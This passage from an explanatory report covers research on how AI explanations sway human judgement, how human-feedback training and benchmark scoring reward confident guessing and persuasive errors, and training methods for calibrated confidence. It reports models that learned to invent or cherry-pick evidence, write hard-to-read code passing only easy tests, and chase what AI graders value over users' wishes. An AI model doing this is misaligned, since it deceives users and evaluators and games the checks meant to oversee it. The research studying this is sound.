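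People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT was given the true claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It called the claim false, then stated that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and been buried in the Bronx. A reader can catch this contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes. If newer models contradict themselves less often, their remaining errors will be harder to catch this way.

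In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions but did not improve people's average accuracy. Persuasive explanations also made them take longer to decide.

### Arguments on both sides

In the last row of the table, ChatGPT argued both for and against each claim. This raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the one-sided explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where that explanation was right, because people no longer had a verdict to follow.

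Which format produces more correct judgements depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let $e$ be its error rate, and let $k$ be how many times worse it is to follow a wrong explanation than to doubt a right one. By these figures, two-sided arguments are better when

$$e \times 0.21 \times k > (1-e) \times 0.14.$$

If both mistakes are equally bad ($k = 1$), the AI has to be wrong more than 40% of the time. If following a wrong explanation is five times as bad, the threshold falls to about 12%. These numbers are rough because each group had only 16 people. We can still see from them why two-sided arguments can look excellent in an experiment with many wrong answers but do little for users of an accurate chatbot.

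Two-sided arguments restored accuracy mainly when ChatGPT could not make a good case for the wrong side. In 42% of their comments, people said they had compared the strength of the two arguments, and in 27% they said both arguments supported the same answer. For example, one false claim concerned the "only" verified original sled prop from the film *Citizen Kane*, and both arguments mentioned more than one sled.

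The method failed when ChatGPT invented a fact for one side. Another false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT repeated that he ranked third when arguing for the claim, and wrote that he ranked fifth when arguing against it. Readers had no way to tell which rank was right, and some chose wrongly.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several explanation formats on people who mostly could not check the answers. High school graduates judged answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

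| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |
| The model's full working | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, every format of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The model's full working widened it as much as two-sided arguments did. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that one-sided explanations and the model's working are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People shown two-sided arguments did accept wrong answers least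 often. However, each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so differences of up to about 14 percentage points could easily be chance.

Based on these figures, two-sided arguments produce more correct judgements than one-sided ones only when the AI is wrong more than about 36% of the time. That threshold is close to the one from the fact-checking experiment. The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time.

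People judged the AI's answers less accurately when they felt the explanation had helped. When they said the full working had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

### Explaining the verdict or explaining the doubt

Reasons can also explain why an AI is more or less certain of its answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared reasons of this kind with reasons for the answer itself. Each of 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. Every verdict came with a percentage for the AI's certainty. One group also read why the AI had reached its verdict. Another read what made it more or less certain, such as a conflict between two sources, and a third got no explanation. Everyone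 could open the two documents behind each verdict before choosing whether to use the verdict or do more research.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The type of explanation had no detectable effect on how often people used the verdicts, how confident they felt in their own decisions or how much they trusted the system. With about 70 people in each group, effects of several points could have gone undetected. Still, there was no sign of the large harm that wrong explanations caused in the 2023 experiment, even though people with explanations opened fewer documents. Some people found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing, which may be one reason those explanations did no better.

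Warren and colleagues think access to the documents made up for differences between the explanations. Participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. One person wrote that the explanations sometimes exposed errors in the AI's logic, and others compared them with the documents to check whether the AI had understood its sources.

Checking was unusually easy in this study. The documents opened with one click in the same window, and the instructions told people to treat them as reasonably reliable. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that gave people links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% clicked on them.

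### When a step is cheaper to check than the answer

These results differ partly because some reasons are easier to check than others. Most people would take a long time to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can confirm it with a short multiplication. By contrast, the statement that Joe Torre ranks third gives the reader nothing easier to check, because it only repeats the claim it is meant to support.

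Suppose an argument has $n$ steps, which cost $c_1, \dots, c_n$ to check, and checking the answer independently costs $C$. Reasons save the reader work when

$$c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_n < C.$$

Rejecting an argument can take even less work, because one bad step is enough. But if one step in ten is bad, a reader who checks three at random has only a 30% chance of finding it, and may become more confident in the answer after finding nothing wrong.

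*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest contrast between answers with and without explanations. In one experiment, people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people found the right answer 27.5% of the time if they saw only its answer, and 47.5% of the time if they also saw its explanation. Explanations also made them more likely to agree with the AI when it was right (89% instead of 63%), and raised their overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own. Each question contained everything needed to check the AI's reasoning, but even with explanations, people failed to correct more than half of its errors.

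The results were worse for visual puzzles, in which people had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. In another experiment, accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when people saw the AI's answer. When they also saw an explanation, accuracy was about the same, at 49%, but their confidence increased. In a separate comparison, people given written explanations corrected only 16% of the AI's errors. Checking a verbal description against a complicated pattern may take almost as much work as solving the puzzle. But the logic and puzzle experiments also used different AI models and had only 20 people per group, so the effort of checking may not fully account for the worse results.

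Reasons also add little when people can already check the answer themselves. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 undergraduates to judge a model's answers to competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answers and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. Reasons seem most useful to people who could not easily produce the answer but can follow an argument for it. The entrance-exam experiment weakly supports this. One-sided arguments raised accuracy from 47% to 61% among people who thought they might solve the problem given time, but only from 47% to 51% among those who said they couldn't.

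Zhu and colleagues compared seven models and found that the more accurate ones tended to make errors that were harder to detect from their explanations. The judges in this comparison were other language models, which had agreed moderately well with the students. Rewording the explanations did not help the judges, but adding new information did. For maths, the researchers had a model compare several solutions to the same problem and point out inconsistencies. For factual questions, they added the results of an outside fact-check.

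Checking each step doesn't protect against a misleading selection of true facts. In the first three conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of conversations in which the model's claims were most accurate. When the model argued for the conspiracy, these conversations still raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. To see what was wrong, a reader needed the missing facts, which can take as much work to find as investigating the question from scratch. An argument for the other side can supply some of them, if its facts are right.

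## How training comes to reward sounding right

People who lack the time or knowledge to check a wrong answer often accept it if it comes with good-sounding reasons. Developers train chatbots using the judgements of such people, and also rely on automatic tests that count only right answers. Both practices can encourage persuasive errors, though neither is meant to. Developers can also train a model to be persuasive on purpose, and in British experiments this tended to make it less accurate.

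### What human raters reward

Training on human feedback usually has three stages. People compare or score a chatbot's answers. A second program, called a *reward model*, learns to predict their scores, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score better with the reward model. The scores reflect what raters think of an answer, so a wrong answer that raters believe can score as high as a right one.

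In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied how different errors affect raters' judgments of quality. Crowdworkers marked errors in 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models, and others scored the same texts for quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered a text's score the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because they take more effort to find.

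The researchers then gave models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the results themselves. Crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors in the assertive texts. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, when the researchers had found fewer. (The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

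Ratings of assertiveness and quality were strongly correlated, at 0.68. Good answers may sound surer, so the correlation alone doesn't show that raters reward assertiveness. The hidden instructions are better evidence. Cautious texts got the worst scores, while assertive ones scored only slightly better than ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that hedges weakened an answer's effect on beliefs, but emphasis added nothing to a plain statement. A chatbot can therefore please raters by dropping its hedges, without saying that it is certain.

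In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training on human feedback (RLHF) affects wrong answers. One small model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote computer programs. Evaluators judged work from before and after the training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

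The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two chatbots' answers. For programs, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest of the available tests.

| Source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
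|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena choices | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest program tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models gave hardly any more right answers than before, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers, including roughly eight of the 9.4 points in the Chatbot Arena version. After training on judgements of similar arguments, evaluators did worse than chance.

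The question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to run. Nobody had asked the models to defend their errors in these ways. An automatic method that is almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs did no better than chance at detecting these errors.

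The conditions favoured this result. Three minutes is too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens carefully, and the study used only two tests per program when an average of 34 were available, which would be unwise for a developer. But Wen and colleagues chose two because their evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. And one of the reward models was trained on judgements of similar arguments by people who had no time limit. The models were small and are now old, so the size of the effect may differ in current chatbots.

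A little algebra shows why the same thing could happen elsewhere. Let $c$ be the share of a model's answers that are right, $r$ the share of right answers that raters approve, and $w$ the share of wrong answers they approve. Then

$$\text{approval} = c\,r + (1-c)\,w.$$

Suppose a fraction $c$ of answers are right, and raters approve a fraction $r$ of right answers and $w$ of wrong ones. Raising the share of right answers by one percentage point raises overall approval by $r-w$ points, so the gain depends on how well raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Raising approval of wrong answers by one point, by making them more convincing, raises overall approval by $1-c$ points. If 60% of answers are right and raters approve 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the first change adds 0.2 points and the second adds 0.4. If training then pushes approval of wrong answers up to 65%, the reward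 for one more point of correctness falls to 0.05 points.

Which of the two a model learns also depends on which is easier. Kalai and colleagues note that feedback training has reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers. Raters can often recognise these, so $r-w$ is probably large for such errors.

More recent work adds little direct evidence about raters. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that reward models inherit people's preference for confident, fluent answers, but it cites a 2024 study and reports no new training experiment. Developers now also use AI systems as graders, which may have their own weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader would value, even when the user wants something else. This is one commentator's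 impression, but the algebra would predict it if AI graders are also easier to convince than to satisfy.

### Why tests reward guessing

Automatic tests compare each answer with a known right one, so they don't rely on raters who can be fooled. Kalai and colleagues argue that these tests create a different problem. Their argument starts with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can work out how to spell a new word from other words, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has so far only been trained to predict text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

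Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions. But in May 2025, the researchers asked a leading model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They blame the way most tests award marks. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a guess has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

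$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p,$$

which beats the zero for abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. A model that wants nothing except a high score, like a student in an exam without penalties, should never leave a blank.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions. Model A responds "I don't know" to the other 400, while model B guesses and gets 40 right. Model B scores 64% and model A 60%, although model B gave 360 false answers and model A gave none. A developer who keeps whichever version scores higher will keep model B.

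*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists eight prominent tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty, including Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) and SWE-bench (programming). Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding a few special tests for hallucination will help much. They want to change how the main tests are scored, for example by penalising wrong answers.

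The argument explains why models guess, but it explains less well why they sound sure. Exams do favour precise answers, since "September 30" can earn a point where "sometime in autumn" might not. But a grader who only checks the date should give "I think it's September 30" the same mark as "September 30", so tests of this kind neither reward nor penalise hedging. Raters who dislike doubt do penalise it, so the two kinds of training together can produce guesses stated as if they were known facts.

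### How often current models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures guessing directly with AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on business, law, health, the humanities, science and software. What it calls the hallucination rate is

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}.$$

The rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't give the right one. It leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all the model's answers are false. The formula also counts a hedged wrong answer the same as a confident one.

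The rates differ widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, both at their highest effort settings. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version of the test introduced in October 2026, gives 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Google had released those two models only to selected users by late October.

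The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have gotten about 22% wrong. The same arithmetic gives Carbon's results from its net score of 54 and its guessing rate.

| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
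| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Partial or not attempted | 10 | 37 |
| Guessing rate | 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Fable and Carbon closely resemble models A and B. Fable would lead by nine points if only right answers counted, although it gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. If wrong answers counted against a model, Carbon would lead by eight points.

A strong model therefore doesn't have to guess often, and guessing can fall without a loss of knowledge. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra guessed 51% of the time, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and got four percentage points more of the questions right. Kalai and colleagues describe an incentive to guess, and these results suggest that developers can resist it to very different degrees.

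### When persuasion is the target

Raters and tests encourage persuasive errors by accident. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately set out to make models persuasive and measured what else changed. They used 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, mostly with a language model that could search the web. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

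One method had models imitate 9,270 especially persuasive conversations. Another used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. The researchers also tried different instructions and compared two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size.

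| Method | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 points, possibly chance | +4.9 points |
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade most (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −10 to −16 points for the most persuasive models |
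| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The last row matters most for ordinary chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues trained neither release, so the change came from whatever OpenAI did between them. Outsiders can't see what that was, and there is no evidence that OpenAI was aiming at persuasion. Still, the comparison shows that a developer's normal updates can make a model noticeably more persuasive and less accurate at the same time.

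By contrast, the researchers estimated that using ten times more computing power in a model's initial training would add only 1.6 points of persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to what the model knew about a person added 0.4. Choosing among draft replies added 0.6 points for commercial models, much less than for open ones. But the method raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. So a group with little money could build its own persuasive chatbot.

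The effective methods all packed more checkable claims into the conversation. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Across the eight kinds of instruction, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. This is a correlation between whole strategies, so it doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, but it fits the finding that information-heavy instructions worked best.

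The researchers also estimated that a model combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in the average condition. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. Most of the increase comes from the larger number of claims, and the rest from the higher share that are inaccurate.

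Stafford argues that the falsehoods are a by-product of the effort to persuade. If so, one likely explanation is that a model soon runs out of well-established facts that support its side and has to use doubtful ones. Selecting replies by how far they change minds doesn't prevent this, because a false claim counts as much as an equally persuasive true one. The imitation result is more encouraging because it shows that training on conversations chosen for their persuasiveness can improve accuracy, though it didn't make the models more persuasive.

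In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI could become more persuasive than even the best human persuaders, because people can produce only so many facts in a nine-minute chat. In a 2026 follow-up, they compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and concluded that AI is more persuasive than experts in written conversation.

### Will better models solve the problem?

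All of this might matter less as models improve. A model that can answer correctly doesn't need to guess or defend an error, and models' knowledge has grown quickly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the guessing test, reported in November that the two most accurate models, GPT-5 and Grok 4, each got 39% of the questions right. By April 2026 the best score was 57%, according to Artificial Analysis, and in October it was 68%, even though the new version of the test had dropped questions that had become too easy.

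Better knowledge reduces errors, but guessing less often can reduce them more. GPT-5's guessing rate was 81%, so it gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. If its accuracy had risen to 68% and it had kept guessing at the same rate, it would have given about 26. If its knowledge had stayed the same but it had guessed at Carbon's rate of 11%, it would have given about 7.

Guessing also doesn't reliably fall as knowledge grows. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, beat Grok 4's accuracy by 14 points. Yet its net score was only 13, which implies that it guessed on well over 80% of the questions it didn't get right. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the next version's guessing rate was 38 points lower. Greater knowledge probably doesn't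 explain the drop, because in April the older version was still among the top three for accuracy and the newer one was not. In September, Artificial Analysis found the lowest guessing rate, 1%, in a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI's models have continued to improve. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is higher than GPT-6 Astra's 51%, but the test changed in between, so the rise may reflect different questions.

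Results from the persuasion experiments are also mixed. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same training, the larger ones were more accurate. Among commercial models, each with its developer's own training, size did not reliably predict accuracy. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which was over two years older.

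For human feedback, the approval formula partly supports the optimists. When 95% of a model's answers are right, making the wrong ones a point more convincing raises approval by only 0.05 points, so training rewards persuasion much less. But people also give better models harder work. If raters can't tell a sound legal analysis or a long program from a flawed one, $r-w$ is close to zero, and their ratings barely reward being right. Zhu and colleagues' finding that more accurate models tend to make errors that are harder to detect also counts against the optimists. Fewer errors can still leave people with as many false beliefs if they accept a larger share of those errors.

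Developers don't have to depend on raters where a program can check the work, as it can for much of mathematics and coding, but the checks have to be thorough. Wen and colleagues' programming model also had an automatic checker, and the model learned to pass two easy tests.

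## Training a model to sound only as sure as it should

Developers could change training that now rewards guesses and confident phrasing. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a model with large gaps in its knowledge can avoid false answers by abstaining when it is unsure. Researchers have tried several ways to train models to convey how sure they should be. Penalizing wrong answers affects whether a model answers at all, rewarding accurate confidence affects the percentage it states, and training on a listener's response affects its wording.

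### Charging for wrong answers

Some exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT, have taken marks off for wrong answers so that students don't gain by guessing wildly. Kalai and colleagues propose the same for language models. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the confidence above which the model should answer. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

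$$p - (1-p) \times \frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$.

At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty as 2 in one place, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so it should abstain. At 80% the expected score is $+0.2$, so it should answer. The penalty for an error is 1 point at $t = 0.5$ and 9 points at $t = 0.9$.

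A larger penalty for wrong answers widens the gap in scores between a cautious model and one that guesses. In Artificial Analysis's guessing test, which deducts 1 point for each wrong answer, Gemini 4 Carbon scored eight points more than Claude Fable 5.1. With a 3-point penalty, it would lead by about 42 points.

That comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had told either model about a 3-point penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, want tests to state the scoring rule in the question itself. They note that the harm an error does depends on the situation. Making up what an acronym stands for usually does less harm than making up how many people a lift can carry. A cautious model that doesn't have the penalty in front of it will do well on some tests and badly on others. If the question states the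 penalty, the same model can do well on all of them by guessing more when the penalty is small, and testers can check whether it does.

Kalai and colleagues also show why developers might resist a fix that works. They tested a simple fix on four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

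### Whether models follow the rule

A stated penalty works only if the model compares its confidence with the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the four models it tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than a program that always abstains.

Moon then tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made them abstain slightly less. The models were responding to the instruction that offered abstention and hardly at all to the penalty for a wrong answer, so the 91% figure alone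 could have misled a tester into thinking they were careful.

The models' poor estimates of their own accuracy do not fully explain this. In another test, Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. The threshold still made little difference.

Gemma 27B, a somewhat larger open model from Google, did better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that its internal confidence predicted when it would abstain. Without a stated threshold, it tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%. A stated threshold affected its decisions, but its own confidence had too little influence on them. An extra percentage point of confidence offset a rise of only about two thirds of a point in the threshold.

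Training can help, but what a model learns may be fragile. Moon trained one of the small models, OLMo 3 7B, to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that was not in its training data. With four thresholds in the training data, it behaved more sensibly, answering 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" at the 0.75 threshold, it answered 93%. A user could easily type something like that without meaning to make the model less cautious.

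A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each of the 12 versions whether its answer was correct, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and withheld any answer whose probability was below the threshold. The table gives rough averages per 1,000 questions, calculated from Moon's results.

| Threshold | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Questions left unanswered |
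|---|---|---|---|
| None (always answer) | 470 | 530 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 320 | 140 | 540 |
| 0.75 | 140 | 30 | 830 |
| 0.9 | 36 | 4 | 960 |

At 0.75 the filter removed about 94% of the wrong answers, but also about 70% of the right ones. That left five questions in six unanswered, which few people would want from a chatbot. These models answered fewer than half the questions correctly even without the filter, and a more accurate model would lose far fewer right answers. Even so, the table shows that having a model say "I don't know" also loses some right answers, and how many depends on how well the model can distinguish them from its wrong ones.

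### Rewarding accurate confidence

A penalty for guessing does nothing about tone. At a threshold of 0.75, a model should answer whether it is 76% or 99% sure, and it can state both answers equally flatly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a percentage with each answer and rewarded it for both the answer and the percentage. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, then

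$$\text{reward} = c - (q - c)^2.$$

Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 90%, its expected reward is

$$0.6 - (0.6 \times 0.1^2 + 0.4 \times 0.9^2) = 0.27.$$

If it states 60%, its expected reward is

$$0.6 - (0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2) = 0.36.$$

Stating 30% would also give 0.27, because understating confidence lowers the expected reward as much as overstating it by the same amount. In general, if an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $q$, the expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right. The first term is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the reward still favors giving the best answer.

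Rewarding a model only for calibration leaves a loophole, because the model could give an absurd answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods of this kind risk teaching models to do this.

The formula also discourages a model from hedging every answer, provided the model can tell which questions it is more likely to get right. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. It would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 60% every time, but its expected reward would be 0.09 lower per question than if it stated 90% for the first half and 30% for the second.

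Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They compared it with the untrained model and with one they rewarded only for right answers. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, measured within ten bands of confidence.

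| Training | Accuracy, familiar questions | Calibration error, familiar questions | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On questions like those used in training, the new reward almost eliminated the average calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. In mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy hardly changed. Prompting alone reduced the error much less. When the researchers told the model trained only for right answers to analyse its uncertainty before stating a percentage, its error on questions like those used in training fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

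The 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, though. The new model's percentages scored 0.69 at separating right answers from wrong ones. That is much better than the model rewarded only for right answers, which scored 0.50, the same as guessing, but readers would still find plenty of errors among the more confident answers.

Moon's attempt to train stated confidence in OLMo 3 went wrong more obviously. Moon trained the model to imitate suitable percentages rather than using a reward. Two of the three resulting versions stated 29% for almost every answer. This made them much less overconfident on average, but users couldn't tell from the percentage which answers to doubt. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to use 14 different percentages.

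### When words are calibrated

When a model states its confidence as a percentage, testers can compare that figure with the share of its answers that are right, regardless of who reads them. A phrase like "I'm fairly sure" has no fixed value. It may persuade one person to rely on an answer and another to look it up, so a developer can't calibrate wording without considering how people interpret it.

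*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration by the estimates readers make. A person reads a model's text and then estimates the chances of different answers to a related question. The text is calibrated for that reader if, for instance, the answers they give a 40% chance turn out to be right 40% of the time. The same paragraph can therefore be calibrated for one reader and misleading for another.

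The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, in two stages to sound only as sure as it should. First, they had another model combine many paragraphs that Llama had written on the same topic, stating claims more confidently the more often they appeared. Llama learned to imitate the combined paragraphs, which expressed confidence with both percentages and phrases such as "I am certain that". The researchers then rewarded Llama for paragraphs that led a reader to give the correct answer a high probability. They used a program as the reader because training required a huge number of readings.

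People who read the resulting model's text made much better calibrated estimates than people who read text from a version trained only to be factual, and they were right about as often. But the instructions told readers to ignore what they already knew and rely on the text, so the experiment shows only that people can interpret this wording correctly when they pay attention to it. They may not pay attention in ordinary use, since Warren and colleagues found that confidence labels and percentages beside an answer barely changed how accurate people thought it was.

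*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) made the listener's decision part of the reward. One model wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and a second model, playing the listener, accepted or rejected each one. The researchers first removed the answer itself from the text, so the listener had to judge by how the reply sounded. Outcomes ranked highest when the listener accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one, lower when it rejected a right answer, and lowest when it accepted a wrong one. The researchers then trained the first model to prefer the kinds of reply that led to better outcomes.

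This resembles the training in Wen and colleagues' experiments, where models also learned what convinces people. But those models could earn a reward by convincing people of something false, which here was the worst possible result. The method does need questions with known answers, so it is harder to use where human raters can't tell whether an answer is right, which is where persuasive errors are most worrying.

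Five people judged answers from the original Mistral 7B and a trained version to about 80 trivia questions whose answers they didn't know. They accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, while the number of right answers they accepted fell from 31 to 30. Part of the improvement probably came from the trained model declining to answer. In a separate test on 1,000 questions, it gave no answer about 25% of the time, compared with less than 1% before training, although none of its training examples showed a model declining to answer.

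The trained model also became more forceful when it was right. When asked what month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it answered "December", stated 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues admit that users may find this rude. But the added forcefulness answers the objection that training a model to express doubt must make its true answers less convincing.

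The results for a large chatbot are less encouraging. With the chat version of Llama 3 70B, the share of the listener's accepted answers that were right rose only from 76% to 79%, and the share of right answers the listener accepted fell from 98% to 87%. If the model gave as many right answers as before, then for every 100 right answers it gave, the listener accepted 11 fewer right answers and about eight fewer wrong ones. That is an improvement only if accepting a wrong answer is at least about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one. The listener in this test was another language model, so people might have reacted differently.

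### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

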